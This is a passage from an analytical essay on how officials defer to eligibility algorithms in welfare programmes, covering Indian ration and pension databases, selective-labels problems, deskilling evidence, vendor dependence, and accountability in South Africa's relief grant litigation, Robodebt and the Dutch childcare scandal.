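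In Telangana, the official starts with much less reason to doubt a flag. Suppose 7.5 percent of flags are wrong. To be 91 percent sure that a particular flag is wrong, he needs evidence about 123 times as likely to come from a wrongly flagged family as from a rightly flagged one. A registration certificate in someone else's name might be that strong, but a crowded house is not. With both reforms, he would need evidence only about seven times as likely, which a careful home visit could often provide.

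The calculation leaves out the work of overriding, so it still doesn't explain Bee's case, where the officials had accepted that the car was not hers. Telangana asked officials for reasons and evidence when they disagreed with the software, but apparently not when they agreed. If that work takes an official 2 units of effort and a wrong acceptance brings him 1 unit of blame, he will accept a flag he knows to be false. Protecting him from blame for mistaken overrides won't change this, since he isn't worried about being mistaken. The agency has to make obvious errors easier to correct, or create consequences for officials who leave them uncorrected.

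Most officials presumably care about more than blame. If distress at leaving a family hungry adds 3 units to what an official suffers for a wrongful removal, he will override when he thinks the flag is at least 71 percent likely to be wrong, instead of 91 percent, leaving aside the paperwork. Sympathy would therefore lower his threshold a lot, but still not to the level that the harm alone would justify. If a wrongful removal does four times as much harm as a wrongful approval, an official who weighed only the harm would override at 20 percent.

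The official's superiors have incentives too. Dedyaev points out that American welfare agencies can easily count the money saved and the violations detected within a budget year, but find it hard to show that a programme has prevented harm. A minister in Telangana who has announced the savings from cancelled cards will see each restored card as reducing that total.

### Officials who ignore algorithms

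Officials do not always defer to algorithms. American judges do not always follow their risk scores, and tax inspectors in Senegal left many of the audits chosen by an algorithm undone. Fear of blame may explain the judges' behavior. Newspapers can name the judge when a released defendant commits a crime, but nobody ever learns that a jailed defendant would have behaved well. If a judge expects a wrongful release to harm him ten times as much as a wrongful detention, he will release only defendants he is more than 91 percent sure will stay out of trouble, so he will reject a recommendation to release someone with an 85 percent chance of doing so.

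The same fear of blame could make a food official follow the software and a judge ignore it, because each chooses the mistake he is less likely to be blamed for. This is an interpretation, and prejudice or a different view of public safety could also explain some of what the judges did. But it predicts behavior better than the claim that people simply trust computers, which cannot explain why judges ignored the software. It also suggests that an agency that gives its officials more freedom to override should look at the direction of their overrides as well as the number.

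All of these officials could choose. Many others work with software that enforces its output, and evidence about advice tells us little about them.

| System | What an official who disagreed could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Risk scores in American courts | Ignore the score | Judges often detained people whom the score would have released |
| Facial recognition in London | Ignore the match | Police believed far too many matches |
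| Samagra Vedika in Telangana | Depart from the output, with reasons and evidence | Officials often sided with the software, even against proof |
| Family database in Haryana | At the local level, request a correction | Pensioners whom officials had met in person stayed "dead" for months |

Training, explanations and protection from blame can affect what officials do in the first three of these systems. They would have made little difference to the data-entry operator in Haryana, who had already asked for the correction. He needed a button that restored the pension at once, with the district office checking his decision afterwards.

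Giving him that button would bring back some opportunity for bribery, since he could also restore a pensioner who had really died and share the money with the family. A district office could limit this by visiting a random sample of the people he had restored. It would only need to check whether they were alive, which takes much less skill than judging whether a family is poor.

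## Does the agency stop learning?

Haryana set up camps to review its family database after pensioners wrongly recorded as dead protested, but nearly three years later the database still listed a living man as dead. The state had corrected individual records but apparently had not found out why the errors kept occurring.

Institutional learning is an agency's ability to notice its errors, find their causes and change its practice. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran 2026), a review of research on national control over AI, adds two practical requirements. Evidence of an error has to reach a body with the power to correct it, and the agency must still have a workable alternative to its current practice. The data-entry operator in Haryana could see that a couple were alive but had no power to correct the error.

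Deferring to an algorithm could interfere with an agency's learning in four ways. The agency may see outcomes only for the cases the algorithm flagged, the people it wronged may never complain, its officials may lose their skills through disuse, and the vendor may keep the knowledge of how the system works to itself. Much of the hollowing-out argument depends on these effects, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

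### Outcomes the agency never sees

Suppose a fraud score flags 1,000 of a district's 100,000 ration cards. Inspectors visit those households and find that 400 are too well off for a card. The department learns that the score was right 40 percent of the time, but nothing about the other 99,000 households. If prosperous grain traders deal in cash and the score never flags them, no inspector visits a trader, and engineers build the next version from data that include no caught traders. The new score will miss them too, even if its hit rate improves every year.

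Past decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes, a problem known as selective labels. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with bail. A court learns whether a defendant will fail to appear only if the judge releases him, so nobody can directly check an algorithm's recommendation to release someone the judge jailed.

The paper's solution, called contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose two judges each get 100 similar defendants, and one releases 90 while the other releases 80. The researcher takes the 90 people the lenient judge released, whose outcomes are all known, and uses the algorithm to pick the ten riskiest to jail. She can then compare how many of the remaining 80 failed to appear with the figure for the strict judge's 80, without guessing what any jailed defendant would have done.

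A food department could try something similar if some inspectors investigate many more families than others. It would have to do so before automating, because once one rule chooses every case, it can no longer compare lenient inspectors with strict ones.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* explains that standard methods for adjusting a biased sample often fail here, even when the records contain everything the experts knew. It proposes filling in some of the missing outcomes from cases on which experts consistently agree. That might work well for doctors, but in a district where every inspector leaves the ruling party's supporters alone, it would treat the inspectors' agreement as evidence that those supporters are honest.

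An agency can sometimes learn from outcomes that another institution records for everyone. Child protection workers in an American county investigate only about 30 percent of the reports they receive, so their files contain little about what happens to the other children. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) used statewide hospital records, which show whether a child later came in with an injury, regardless of whether a social worker had visited. The trial randomly selected the reported families for which workers could see a risk score from 1 to 20, which they were free to ignore. Injury-related hospitalisations fell by 21 percent among the children in those families, although the overall rate of investigation did not change. An agency that looked only at its count of investigations might have concluded that the score made no difference.

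Few food departments keep such a record. Clinic data might reveal hunger among families removed from the ration list, but someone would have to match patients to the list, which can produce false matches.

The more reliable remedy is to investigate some cases at random. The American tax authority audits a small random sample of returns to estimate tax evasion across the population, and uses a score to pick other returns likely to bring in money. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) models this practice. In its tests, making 10 percent of audits random reduced the bias in such estimates by a factor of more than 2.5. Most random audits will find little, and an agency short of inspectors will resent spending their time on them. Senegal's tax administration still agreed to choose a tenth of the desk audits in its experiment by lottery.

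Complete data can also mislead if they measure the wrong thing. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a commercial algorithm that chose patients for extra care by predicting their health spending. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm selected too few Black patients. Comparing its predictions with actual spending would not have revealed the problem. The child protection score has a milder form of this problem, because it predicts the agency's own decision about whether to put a child in foster care.

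### Errors that never return as complaints

Many agencies judge a system by how often they have to reverse its decisions. Suppose software removes 10,000 households from the ration list, and 3,000 of them are entitled to grain. Only 150 of those 3,000 appeal, because the others never got a letter, cannot afford to miss a day's work, or think they would lose. A fifth of the appeals succeed, so the department reverses 30 removals and records an error rate of 0.3 percent, when the true rate is 30 percent.

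The recorded rate is the product of three numbers:

recorded rate = true error rate × share of wronged households that appeal × share of their appeals that succeed

Only the first number describes the software. The table changes one thing at a time, except in the last row, which combines two changes: better letters lead more families to appeal, and better hearings let more of them win.

| | Entitled households removed | Share that appeal | Share of appeals that succeed | Recorded error rate |
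|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3,000 | 5% | 20% | 0.3% |
| The software makes twice as many errors | 6,000 | 5% | 20% | 0.6% |
| The appeals office becomes stricter | 3,000 | 5% | 10% | 0.15% |
| Letters and hearings improve | 3,000 | 50% | 80% | 12% |

A minister who trusts the recorded rate would hardly notice that the software had become twice as bad. He would also think that better letters and hearings had made the software 40 times worse, so he would have a reason not to pay for them. The 5 percent figure is hypothetical, and the real share may be higher, as it probably was in Telangana after the Supreme Court's order.

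The department can find the true rate without waiting for complaints. It could draw 400 of the 10,000 removed households by lottery and send somebody to each home. If 30 percent of all the removed households are entitled, about 19 out of 20 such samples will give an estimate within 4.5 percentage points of the truth:

1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 400) ≈ 0.045

If an inspector can visit eight homes a day, two inspectors would finish 400 visits in five weeks. The precision depends almost entirely on the number of visits rather than the number of removals, so 400 visits would be nearly as informative about the 179,825 cards in Delhi's order.

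The inspectors do have to find the families selected for the sample. Suppose they cannot find 100 of the 400 households, and 90 of the other 300 are entitled. The estimate is still 30 percent, but the true share in the sample could be from 22.5 percent, if none of the missing households is entitled, to 47.5 percent, if all of them are. The missing families may well be those who had to leave in search of work. A sample of 400 is also too small for precise estimates about particular groups. If it includes 20 widows living alone, the margin of error for them is about 20 percentage points either way.

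Inspectors can also repeat the software's mistake if they know its result or consult the same database. The department could send a second inspector to 40 of the homes without telling her what the first one found, and see how often the two agree.

Skilled staff who see the outcomes can also miss a system's failures. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a study of 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 percent of its alerts were false. Doctors dealt with one alert at a time and could not judge the model's performance across a whole hospital. A clerk who handles one ration card at a time has the same difficulty, and she usually doesn't learn what happened to the family.

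Clerks sometimes recognise an error that the family does not report, but they may keep quiet. Niu retells a story from the Qin dynasty in which the chancellor Zhao Gao brought the emperor a deer and called it a horse. Some officials agreed with him, and he later had those who had said "deer" prosecuted. Niu argues that accurate information stops reaching the top once people suffer for passing it on. A clerk who speaks up in a modern office is more likely to get a reputation for obstruction than to be prosecuted, but that may still be enough to silence someone on a temporary contract.

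### Skills that officials stop using

An agency that finds an error still needs someone who can work out what the right decision would have been. Most studies that measure whether people lose such skills come from medicine.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced software to highlight growths during bowel examinations. The software was on some days and off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without it in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

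Disuse probably does not explain this fall. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they carried out nearly half of the later examinations without the software, so they are unlikely to have forgotten within three months how to find a growth. They may have become less watchful after getting used to help, or the patients may have changed in ways that adjustments for age and sex did not capture. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination stayed almost the same.

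A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of similar software. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before using the software and 27.2 percent afterwards. For inexperienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with the software and was 36.3 percent after its removal, but the difference between the first and last phases almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between doctors.

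The Norwegian result is reassuring but not conclusive. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth after the software's removal could have been anywhere from 24 percent lower to 12 percent higher than before, so a moderate loss remains possible. The Polish estimate of a 31 percent reduction is outside this range, but the margins of error overlap and the two studies counted different kinds of growth. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Together, the two studies make a large and general loss of skill among experienced doctors look less likely than the Polish result alone suggested.

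The risk may be greater for people who have not yet learned the job. Bauer, Nofer and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Discontinuing Machine Learning Decision Support*, paid people online to solve a series of logic puzzles. One group had a computer's predictions for the first half and then lost them without warning, while another never had them. Once the predictions stopped, it emerged that people who had relied on them had learned less about solving the puzzles, and performance dropped most among those who had trusted them blindly. A new inspector who starts work after the software arrives is in a similar position, though solving a logic puzzle is very different from assessing a household's finances.

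Older workplace studies differ on whether employees lose skills when they use software. Bauer and colleagues cite an IT services company whose accountants had lost skills to their software, which became apparent only when they lost access to it. They also cite an Egyptian case in which employees kept their skills after new business software arrived, because they recognised that it needed their knowledge to work properly.

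None of these studies concerns officials deciding who gets a benefit. The closest is *Algorithmic Decision-Making in Public Services* (2026), which examines two public services where automated decisions eroded important staff skills and gave many citizens a bad experience. The worry therefore does not rest only on an analogy with medicine. But two cases cannot show how common the problem is, and a service that chose a bad system may have managed its staff badly in other ways. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, describes research on how AI might affect public-sector staff as limited.

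Knowledge also belongs to an organisation as a whole. In *Substituting Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Balasubramanian, Ye and Xu (2022) argue that replacing people's decisions with machine learning can reduce both the variety of an organisation's working methods and its members' understanding of why those methods succeed. If three inspectors deal differently with a relative who has left home, their department can compare the approaches and find out which causes the fewest mistakes, but it can't make that comparison if one rule covers every such family. The article is theoretical and offers no measurements, and in a corrupt office some of the variety is just favouritism.

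The loss of expertise may become harmful when conditions change. According to idw, a German science news service, Jin Gerlach and Don Lange describe a cycle in companies in which employees leave or forget skills they no longer practise, new recruits learn less, and the model becomes outdated. Repairing the model then requires the expertise the company has lost. A ration office would face this problem if a drought made thousands of households poor and its score still relied on patterns from better years.

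LSE's *Banking AI Gains Without Hollowing Workforce Capabilities*, a reflection by public policy students, says that public bodies often list the skills their staff should have, but few appear to monitor whether those skills are decaying. An essay in Social Europe proposes a "dependency index", which would measure the gap between what an institution's staff can do with a system and without it.

The gap between officials' scores with and without the software would be a poor warning sign on its own, because it can widen when the software improves. If officials decide 85 of 100 test cases correctly with the software and 60 without it, the gap is 25. A better version of the software might raise the first score to 95 and the gap to 35, even though the officials still score 60 unaided. An agency should therefore track the unaided score over time, using test cases whose right answers somebody has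 established by a proper visit.

### Knowledge that stays with the vendor

When a food department discovers that its software has recorded a rickshaw puller as the owner of another man's car, someone has to find the cause, which may be a missing date of birth, a mistyped name or a match-score cut-off that is too low. If only the vendor can see the code and the scores, the department can report the error but not diagnose it. The vendor could correct that one match without changing the cut-off, and nobody in the department would know that thousands of similar errors remained.

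A department unhappy with its vendor may find it hard to leave. Tran lists what a public service might have to do to change cloud providers: rewrite its applications, transfer large amounts of data, replace the services that check identities and monitor the system, rebuild any models it has adapted, and retrain its staff. A government can have full legal authority over a service and still be unable to move it without interrupting payments. Owning the building that houses the computers does not solve this if a supplier controls the software, security updates and prices.

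Tran's indicators from the OECD, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank measure countries' resources, but they mostly don't measure whether a government can correct or abandon a system. The review's cases are the United States, China and France, which can all draw on far more engineers than a state food department can.

A weak agency could lose the ability to change a system that still appears to work. Suppose a donor pays a company to build an eligibility check with an income limit of ₹6 lakh, and the support contract ends after three years. The software keeps running, but nobody in the department can edit the limit. With inflation at 5 percent a year, the limit would be worth about ₹3.7 lakh in today's money after ten years. The rule would have become much stricter without any minister deciding to tighten it, and the dashboard would show only that more families were ineligible.

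Vendors can also help agencies learn. A company with 20 government clients may find a fault at one office and fix it for all of them, which a department with two engineers could not do. For the department to learn from this, its contract would have to require the company to disclose the fault, explain its cause and identify the past decisions it affected. Otherwise, families who lost their cards because of the fault stay off the list even after the company fixes the software.

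An agency that brings the work in-house depends on fewer people. *Navigating Power Dynamics in the Public Sector through AI-driven Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Mahroof, Weerakkody and Hussain, 2025) found that in-house analysts who understand both the technology and the institution become increasingly influential, and recommends building wider skills so that an organisation relies on them less. A department with one such analyst could lose most of its knowledge of the system if she left for a better-paid job at a private company. A written record of each change and the reason for it would at least give her successor somewhere to start.

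### Did the paper office learn?

Agencies did not learn from all their mistakes before automation either, so it would be unfair to compare an automated agency with an ideal one. Selective labels existed before software, because an inspector who visits only the families he suspects never finds out about the others. Wronged families had even less to show an appeals officer when the decision was a remark in an inspector's notebook. In the opinion piece *Learning as infrastructure*, Ballesteros (2025) argues that most bureaucracies were built for accountability and predictability in fairly stable conditions, not for continuous adaptation.

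The officials may not have had much skill to lose either. People learn little from practice without feedback, as the property valuers in Dakar illustrated. An inspector who wrongly removes a family seldom hears what happened to them, so 20 years of such decisions may have made him more confident but no more accurate. Automation puts more skill at risk where officials did get feedback, for instance because they returned to the same villages every season.

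Digital records can make some errors countable for the first time. Haryana's chief minister could tell the assembly exactly how many pensions the state had stopped because of the database and how many of the recipients it later found eligible. Counting the pensions that local officials had wrongly refused in earlier years would be much harder, because somebody would have to find and read the files in every district office.

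An agency can also test a new rule on old cases. Delhi's food department ordered 144,075 cards cancelled over one family member's income. It could calculate how many of those families would keep their cards if the limit applied to average income per person. With complete records, this might take an analyst an afternoon, whereas an office with paper records would have to reopen every file. The calculation could not show which high earners had moved out or which families earned cash, so the department would still have to visit some families.

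How much learning an agency loses by automating depends on what its officials did before. If inspectors visited homes and told their superiors what they found, ending the visits cuts off information that no database will replace. If they filled in the forms at their desks without visiting, the agency loses little and may gain its first usable record of its own decisions.

The department could also use software to deliberately restore some of the variety that Balasubramanian and colleagues expect organisations to lose. It could apply the current income rule in half of its offices, chosen by lottery, and the per-person rule in the rest, then visit a random sample of families in both groups. Families with the same income would then be treated differently depending on their address, which is hard to justify if some lose their grain. The department could avoid this by using both rules only to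 decide which families to visit, and cancelling a card only after a visit.

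## Who can be made to answer for a wrong decision?

If a food department visits a sample of families and finds that its software wrongly removed some of them, it still has to establish who made the mistake. When Telangana refused Bismillah Bee a ration card because of another man's car, a clerk had typed the names, an engineer had decided how similar two records had to be to count as a match, the state's leaders had decided that owning a car disqualifies a family, and officials had made the final decision. Each of them could truthfully say that the outcome also depended on someone else.

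### Many hands and the nearest person

The American political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials. He preferred to ask about each person separately whether they contributed to the outcome, and whether they acted out of ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance is a poor excuse for someone whose job was to find out. Thompson rejected the common solution of blaming whoever is at the top, because a minister may know nothing about the case, and announcing that she takes responsibility has little effect on her if she keeps her job. He also rejected blaming the whole organisation, because in practice this excuses everyone in it.

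On this test, the officials who accepted that the car was not Bee's and still refused her are easier to blame than the engineer, who had never heard of her. He would be more to blame if he knew that his cut-off would match thousands of strangers.

The public often blames one person anyway. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, and here a person absorbs the blame, which protects the machine's reputation. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel showed that a valve had received the signal to close, and the operators thought it meant that the valve had closed. Many accounts blamed the accident on operator error. The West Bengal registration officers who said that voters would blame them for the Election Commission's deletions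 feared the same treatment.

In *The Blame Game* (2011), the British public administration scholar Christopher Hood argued that people blame someone when they see a harm as avoidable and think that person caused it. A minister can therefore try to avoid blame by disputing the harm, handing the task to another body, or adopting a procedure that makes the result look like nobody's choice. An automated eligibility check helps her do all three. She can describe refusals as fraud prevented, refer complaints to the agency, and say that the computer treats everyone alike.

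Some critics go further and claim that this suits governments that want to spend less. A minister who openly removes two million people from a grant has to defend the cut in parliament, but if a stricter check removes them, the public sees two million people who individually failed to qualify. South Africa is the best place to test this claim because a judge there has examined the government's reasons.

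### How South Africa decides who gets its relief grant

In May 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, South Africa began paying unemployed adults R350 a month. The payment, called the Social Relief of Distress grant, is now R370, or about $23. The Department of Social Development makes the rules, the South African Social Security Agency runs the grant, and the National Treasury oversees the budget.

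The checks went wrong almost immediately. According to allAfrica's history of the grant, the agency rejected 3.3 million early applications, 2.1 million of them because the applicants appeared in Unemployment Insurance Fund records. The agency later said that up to 85 percent of those 2.1 million rejections, or nearly 1.8 million, may have been wrong.

*Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025), the High Court's judgment on the grant, describes the regulations that the minister issued in April 2022. They allowed only online applications, cut the monthly income limit from R595 to R350, and gave a check of the applicant's bank account precedence over any conflicting database. Approvals fell from 10.9 million in March to 5.6 million in April. Black Sash, a civil society organisation, went to court that June, and the government agreed in a settlement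 to raise the limit to R624, then the official food poverty line. By 2023 the poverty line had risen to R760, but the limit was still R624.

An applicant filled in an online form that asked how she supported herself and how much money she had received in the past month. The agency looked for her name in the records of the tax authority, the unemployment fund, the student aid scheme and the home affairs department. Her bank checked how much money had come into her account. If the agency refused her, she had 90 days to appeal online to a tribunal whose members the minister appointed. She could not send the tribunal any evidence that she had left out of her application, although the application form gave her no way to upload extra documents.

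Buhle Sibya, an unemployed mother in KwaZulu-Natal, received the grant from March 2021 until January 2023, when the agency told her the bank check had found additional income. Daily Maverick's *A peak behind South Africa’s digitalised grants system* (2026) quotes her testimony that the only money she had received was R1,000 towards her mother's burial. Hers was one of 79 such accounts before the High Court.

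Several bodies had a hand in her refusal.

| Choice | Who made it | Who carried it out |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only online applications | The minister of social development | The agency |
| Set the income limit | The minister, with the finance minister's agreement and, for the R624 figure, after a lawsuit | The agency and the banks |
| Check government databases | The minister allowed it and the agency chose to do it | The agency, using other bodies' records |
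| Check bank accounts | The minister allowed it and the agency chose to do it | Banks working for the agency |
| Count every deposit as income | The department and the agency, in how they read the regulations | The banks and the agency |
| Refuse new evidence on appeal | The minister | The tribunal |
| Decide how much money is available | The Treasury proposes and Parliament votes | The department and the agency |

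The agency had more choice than a body that only follows orders. Under the regulations, it "may" use the databases and the banks, so the minister had allowed these checks without requiring them.

### What the High Court decided

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, a campaign group, sued the department and the agency in 2023. The finance minister joined the case to oppose them. On 23 January 2025, Judge Leonard Twala ruled mostly against the government.

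The judge ordered the agency to accept applications at its offices as well as online. He ruled that "income" means money a person receives regularly from work, business or investments, and that "financial support" means regular money the person has a legal right to. Under these definitions, a relative's contribution to a funeral counts as neither. He struck down the database checks, the bank check, the ban on new evidence in appeals, and a rule that let the agency stop paying people once the year's budget ran out. He also ruled that the agency had acted unlawfully by failing to pay people it had already approved, an undisputed 10 to 15 percent of whom went unpaid each month.

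Twala found both the grant and the income limit unconstitutionally low, but he left the new amounts to the ministers, who had four months to produce a plan. Daily Maverick mistakenly reports that he ordered the grant raised to R624, which is the income limit he found too low.

The government won a few points. Twala agreed that a grant on this scale needs safeguards against fraud, and he allowed both of the application form's questions about money.

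Twala's ruling on the bank check went further than it had to. As an alternative, the applicants had proposed that the agency ignore the bank results until it fixed specific faults, such as counting money twice when one household member passed it to another. Twala invalidated the check completely, which makes it easier for the state to argue that his order would leave the grant unprotected. He also objected that officials had "unfettered discretion" when a bank result and a database disagreed. This is odd because he had just noted that the bank result took precedence, which left officials almost no discretion.

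### The state's appeal

Damons (2025), in *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant*, reported that Twala himself gave the government permission to appeal. His orders have no effect while the appeal is pending. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and reserved its judgment. In late November, allAfrica reported that the department was still waiting for the judgment and that the Treasury had insisted on delaying a planned permanent income grant until it was delivered.

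The state mainly argues that Twala misunderstood what the grant is. According to Bizcommunity's *SRD grant increase is “simply unaffordable” says Treasury*, the department and the agency say that Parliament approves it each year as temporary relief, so it need not work like a permanent grant. The Treasury says that extending it to 18 million people and adjusting it for inflation would cost R93.5 billion a year, compared with R35.2 billion in March 2025. Damons (2026), in *South Africa*, reports that the Treasury's lawyer told the court the cost could reach R139 billion and argued that judges should not tell the government how to spend its money.

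This is a serious objection to the orders on the size of the grant, since courts are poorly placed to set budgets, but it is a much weaker defence of the checks. If the country can afford to pay only eight million people, that is a reason to lower the limit or shrink the grant, but not to refuse people who meet the current limit.

The Treasury also defends counting gifts. In its example, someone who receives a R1,000 gift one month and nothing the next qualifies only in the second month. This is consistent with month-to-month relief, but Sibya's testimony suggests that she lost the grant for longer than a month. The Treasury says that income has always meant money an applicant can use "in a given month to survive". Sibya's burial money would not count even under that definition, but the bank check counted it because a bank cannot tell what a deposit is for.

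The department's defence of online applications is poor. It argues that the applicants in the court case relied on complaints posted on X, and that this proves the people who need the grant have internet access. But people without it could not have complained on X. SABC News' *SRD grant legal battle heads to Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026) reports the applicants' estimate that roughly 14 percent of those eligible have no internet access.

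Herman van Eeden, the lawyer for the department and the agency, made the most practical argument. He told the appeal judges that about 15 million people were on the system and that replacing automation with human decisions would cause "administrative paralysis". If an official spent ten minutes on each person every month, the agency would need more than 15,000 full-time officials. But it could let software approve people and have officials review only disputed refusals. About 8.5 million people receive the grant. If a tenth of the other 6.5 million objected in a given month, and each objection took 20 minutes, the agency would need about 1,350 officials, which is a large number for a grant of R370 but far from enough to cause paralysis.

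If the state loses, it wants at least 12 months before the ruling takes effect, because it expects fraud once the checks stop. In 2024, two Stellenbosch University students did find that people were applying with the identity numbers of others who had just turned 18. But the bank check probably does little to stop this, since a newly opened account in a stolen name would show no income.

### Two figures from the applicants

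Roberts (2026) reports in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* that the applicants described a system that had a 33 percent database error rate and rejected 99 percent of appeals. They called these figures a "massive red flag".

Both are the applicants' claims, and the state has not accepted them. The first is close to an estimate they had cited in the High Court, that the agency was falsely rejecting 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, or about 35 percent. The estimate comes from a 2021 report credited to a university research unit and a Treasury team. The researchers inferred it from how old the unemployment records were and how often people changed jobs, and did not check individual cases.

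If the 99 percent rejection rate is correct, it is strong evidence that the appeals were useless. It is only weak evidence about the checks and cannot show how many refusals were wrong, because a tribunal that may not look at new evidence will see the same bank result as the agency and probably reach the same decision, whether or not the result is right. Sibya, for example, could not have sent the tribunal a receipt from the undertaker.

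The state's lawyers conceded in the High Court that the appeal process was too narrow, but they relied on appeals as the remedy for mistakes, both then and in August 2026.

### Did the checks exist to save money?

Kelle Howson, a researcher at the Institute for Economic Justice, told Daily Maverick (*SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people*, 2026) that the government added the barriers after the Treasury had set the budget. She said nobody had based that budget on how many people needed the grant, so the department and the agency had to find ways to keep the number of recipients down.

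The Treasury told the High Court that the online form and the bank check were there to keep out ineligible people. It pointed out that nobody had ever gone unpaid because the money ran out, and that any reasonable system tries to prevent fraud and mistaken payments.

Twala agreed with the critics that the government kept the bank check in order to reduce the number of recipients and the cost. Daily Maverick also quotes a passage from the judgment that the department and the agency had stayed within budget by keeping deserving people out. That passage comes from Twala's summary of the applicants' argument, although he reached much the same conclusion himself.

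The strongest evidence comes from the department. allAfrica reports that the department had R44 billion for 10.5 million people in 2022 and said it had introduced the bank test to stay within that amount. Only 5.2 million people then qualified, less than half the number budgeted for. Staying within the budget would not have required such a strict test. The government may have wanted to save more, or it may not have known how many people the test would exclude.

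Because fewer people qualified under the test, the Treasury cut the following year's budget to R36 billion, and the smaller budget then seemed to justify the test. According to SABC News' *IEJ says SRD grant income assessment is exclusionary* (2026), the applicants' lawyer told the appeal court that the government has never spent the grant's whole budget.

There is good evidence that the government used the checks to control spending, but much less evidence that anyone deliberately made it unclear who was responsible. The minister issued the regulations openly. The cut was hard to see because people received separate refusals, each of which appeared to be about the applicant's own bank account.

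### Who informed, who explained and who suffered consequences?

The four bodies did very differently on the three parts of Bovens's definition of accountability.

| | Information | Explanation | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department | Published its regulations | Left most of its defence to the Treasury | Lost the case, but the orders are suspended |
| Agency | Told Sibya the bank had found income | Did not say how it would fix the missed payments | Must produce a plan, but that order is suspended too |
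| Banks | Outsiders obtained documents about their contracts | Were not parties to the case | None from the court |
| Treasury | Gave the court figures on debt and spending | Defended the whole system | Lost the case and shares the legal costs |

Twala wrote that the department and the agency had "totally abdicated their responsibilities" by leaving the Treasury to answer for them. The Treasury had claimed a veto over the rules for the grant. The law requires the finance minister's agreement on money, but Twala held that it does not let that minister dictate the rules. The court therefore heard the fullest explanation from the Treasury, which in his view had no authority over much of what it was explaining.

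The banks hardly appear in the dispute. Open Secrets, an investigative organisation, obtained documents showing that the agency had contracted six of them to run means tests from March 2025 to July 2027. If a bank accurately reports a R1,000 deposit, the mistake lies in treating the deposit as income. But if a bank reported money that had never arrived, which the applicants said sometimes happened, the person refused would have no contract with the bank covering that check and might not know which office to ask.

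Elish's crumple zone doesn't quite fit the grant because no official decides the individual case. The applicant is the nearest person, and some of the blame fell on her. The government argued that applicants should keep their details up to date in the government's own databases, an argument Twala called "absurd".

The lawsuits have still brought some gains while the orders are suspended. The Black Sash case led to a higher income limit within about two months. In 2024, after the department and the agency had filed their defence, the government raised the grant by R20, although it had insisted that it couldn't afford to. It did not tell the court why, or where the money had come from. Twala quotes an earlier Constitutional Court judgment which welcomed that having to explain a policy in court had led a city to improve it.

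### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Rich countries with strong courts and good records have also failed in this way, so weak capacity does not explain everything that went wrong in South Africa.

Australia's welfare department used a scheme known as Robodebt to look for people it had overpaid. It took a person's yearly income from the tax office and divided it evenly across 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second, when she claimed unemployment benefit. The department would assume she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including when she had no work. It would tell her she owed money unless she could prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips several years old. The arithmetic was easy to understand, and the tax records were mostly accurate.

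The Dutch tax authority reclaimed a whole year's childcare benefit from parents over small mistakes, such as a missing signature or an unpaid contribution. A risk model that treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk helped select applications for closer checks, but officials and judges insisted that the law required full repayment. The highest administrative court accepted that reading until October 2019.

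| | Australia | Netherlands | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning inside government | Lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging had no legal basis | An official's memo in 2017 recommended compensation | The agency acknowledged that most of its early unemployment-fund rejections might be wrong |
| Outside criticism | Public complaints from late 2016 | Ombudsman's report in 2017 | First major lawsuit over the 2022 rules that June |
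| Government gave way | November 2019 | 2019 | Still appealing in November 2026 |
| Money for victims | About A$750 million refunded, with more in later settlements | At least €30,000 for each recognised parent | None ordered |
| Individuals | Findings of misconduct against 12 current and former officials | The cabinet resigned in 2021, but prosecutors did not charge tax officials | None named in the judgment |

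Early warnings went unheeded in all three countries. In Australia, a tribunal member ruled in March 2017 that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, so no higher court had to settle the question for all cases, and the government kept using averaging for more than two years. South Africa's courts have been no slower. The Institute for Economic Justice received a judgment about 18 months after suing.

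The three cases differ most clearly in repayment, although three are too few to establish why. Australia had a record of what it had wrongly collected from each person, so it could send the money back. South Africa's errors were mostly failures to pay, and to repay people the agency would have to work out who had been poor in which months, using the records that caused the mistakes. The Dutch partly avoided this problem by paying a flat amount, though parents still waited years for a full settlement. South Africa could do the same on a smaller scale. A year of the grant for one million wrongly refused people would cost R4.4 billion, about an eighth of the grant's total cost in March 2025. Twala did not order any back payments, and nothing in his judgment suggests that the applicants asked for them.

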